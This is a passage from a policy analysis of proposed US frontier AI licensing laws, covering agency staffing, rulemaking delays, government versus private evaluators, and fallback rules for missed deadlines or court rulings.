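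CAISI would also have to hire from the laboratories, and some of its staff would expect to return to them. Barring staff from handling a former employer's case would reduce the conflict of interest but leave fewer qualified people for each review. Special hiring rules could speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap with the laboratories.

There seems to be no current public count of CAISI's staff. Khan estimates that the June House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and considers expert staff a tighter constraint than computing. If half of the funding went to staff at $400,000 each, CAISI could employ 125 people. With about five frontier companies, that is 25 people per company if none of them write standards, supervise private evaluators or defend decisions in court.

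Rulemaking would be slow even with enough staff. The White House can take up to 90 days to review an important draft rule. The public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule. A second White House review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer comments. METR's time horizon would double two or three times in that period. The agency would also need approval for new reporting forms, which can take months. Mark and Scher give a maximum of 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 when the final 60-day review is included.

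Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. The law already exempts military matters and emergencies, but courts read the emergency exception narrowly. Khan points out that an exemption would lose the benefits of public comment, which makes it harder for industry to rewrite rules quietly and gives companies time to plan. Congress could keep the full procedure for the general standards and let the agency set the technical tests in each licence, which it could do much faster.

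### Government or private evaluators?

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists six minimum conditions for a federal law:

1. Developers do not set the safety standards alone.
2. The standards are mandatory, and government sets and enforces them.
3. Models pass substantive evaluations before release, and evaluation continues afterwards.
4. A clear procedure lets government restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases.
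5. Independent examiners verify compliance, and government does this work until a sound private market exists.
6. Federal law overrides state law only narrowly, and only if it meets the other conditions.

S. 2938 fails the second condition because it has no standard to enforce. Anthropic's draft fails the fifth and sixth because its evaluators certify themselves and it overrides state laws on frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act appears to come closest to meeting the conditions. The MONITOR Act relies on private evaluators from the start, which ARI considers premature.

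Khan also doubts the need to begin with private evaluators. Such evaluators help when an agency has too many products to examine itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and have no client to please. Private firms can pay higher salaries and expand more easily as the number of models grows. They are harder for a President to direct but easier for a developer to influence, particularly if the developer chooses and pays them. Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the FAA felt similar pressure.

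ARI's plan would move in three phases from government examinations alone to a mix of government and outside evaluators. At first, the government would do all the examinations. In the second phase, each developer would also hire one accredited evaluator for each type of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one evaluator and the government would assign another, while still doing some examinations itself. Developers would pay evaluators through a fund run by the regulator, no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and evaluators would have to rotate. A marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review.

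The second phase protects best against both kinds of influence, because a politically motivated government finding and a lenient private one would each be easy to notice. It also costs the most, and two teams trained in the same few laboratories could still make the same mistake.

### Formality or accidental halt

The effect of a strict law can depend on what happens when the agency fails to decide. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency can examine 12. If nobody may release a model without a decision, the backlog reaches eight models after one year and 16 after two, when a new applicant would wait 16 months. If a missed deadline means approval, eight of the 20 models go on sale without a full examination. Developers could increase that number by submitting many minor versions at once.

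OpenAI's proposal is a milder case, since CAISI could not block a release even after a full evaluation. But the proposal would let developers release models without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. This would help with a temporary rush, but an agency permanently short of staff would use the extension every time.

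A court can produce the same two results by accident. If a judge suspends the whole licensing law during a lawsuit, developers can release models as they did before. If the judge strikes down only the agency's tests, perhaps because officials skipped the public comment period, unlicensed release stays banned but nobody can qualify for a licence. Judges sometimes leave a faulty rule in force while an agency corrects it, but they do not have to.

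A government shutdown could also stop approvals. During the 43-day shutdown in late 2025, the FDA could not accept new drug applications that required a fee.

Congress could write the fallback into the law. If the agency missed an extended deadline or lost its rules in court, Tamarisk could get provisional permission to offer the model online, where it can still be withdrawn, but not to publish the weights. Earlier tests could apply until the agency replaced the ones the court rejected. Application fees would let the agency's budget grow with its work, if Congress let it spend them during a shutdown.
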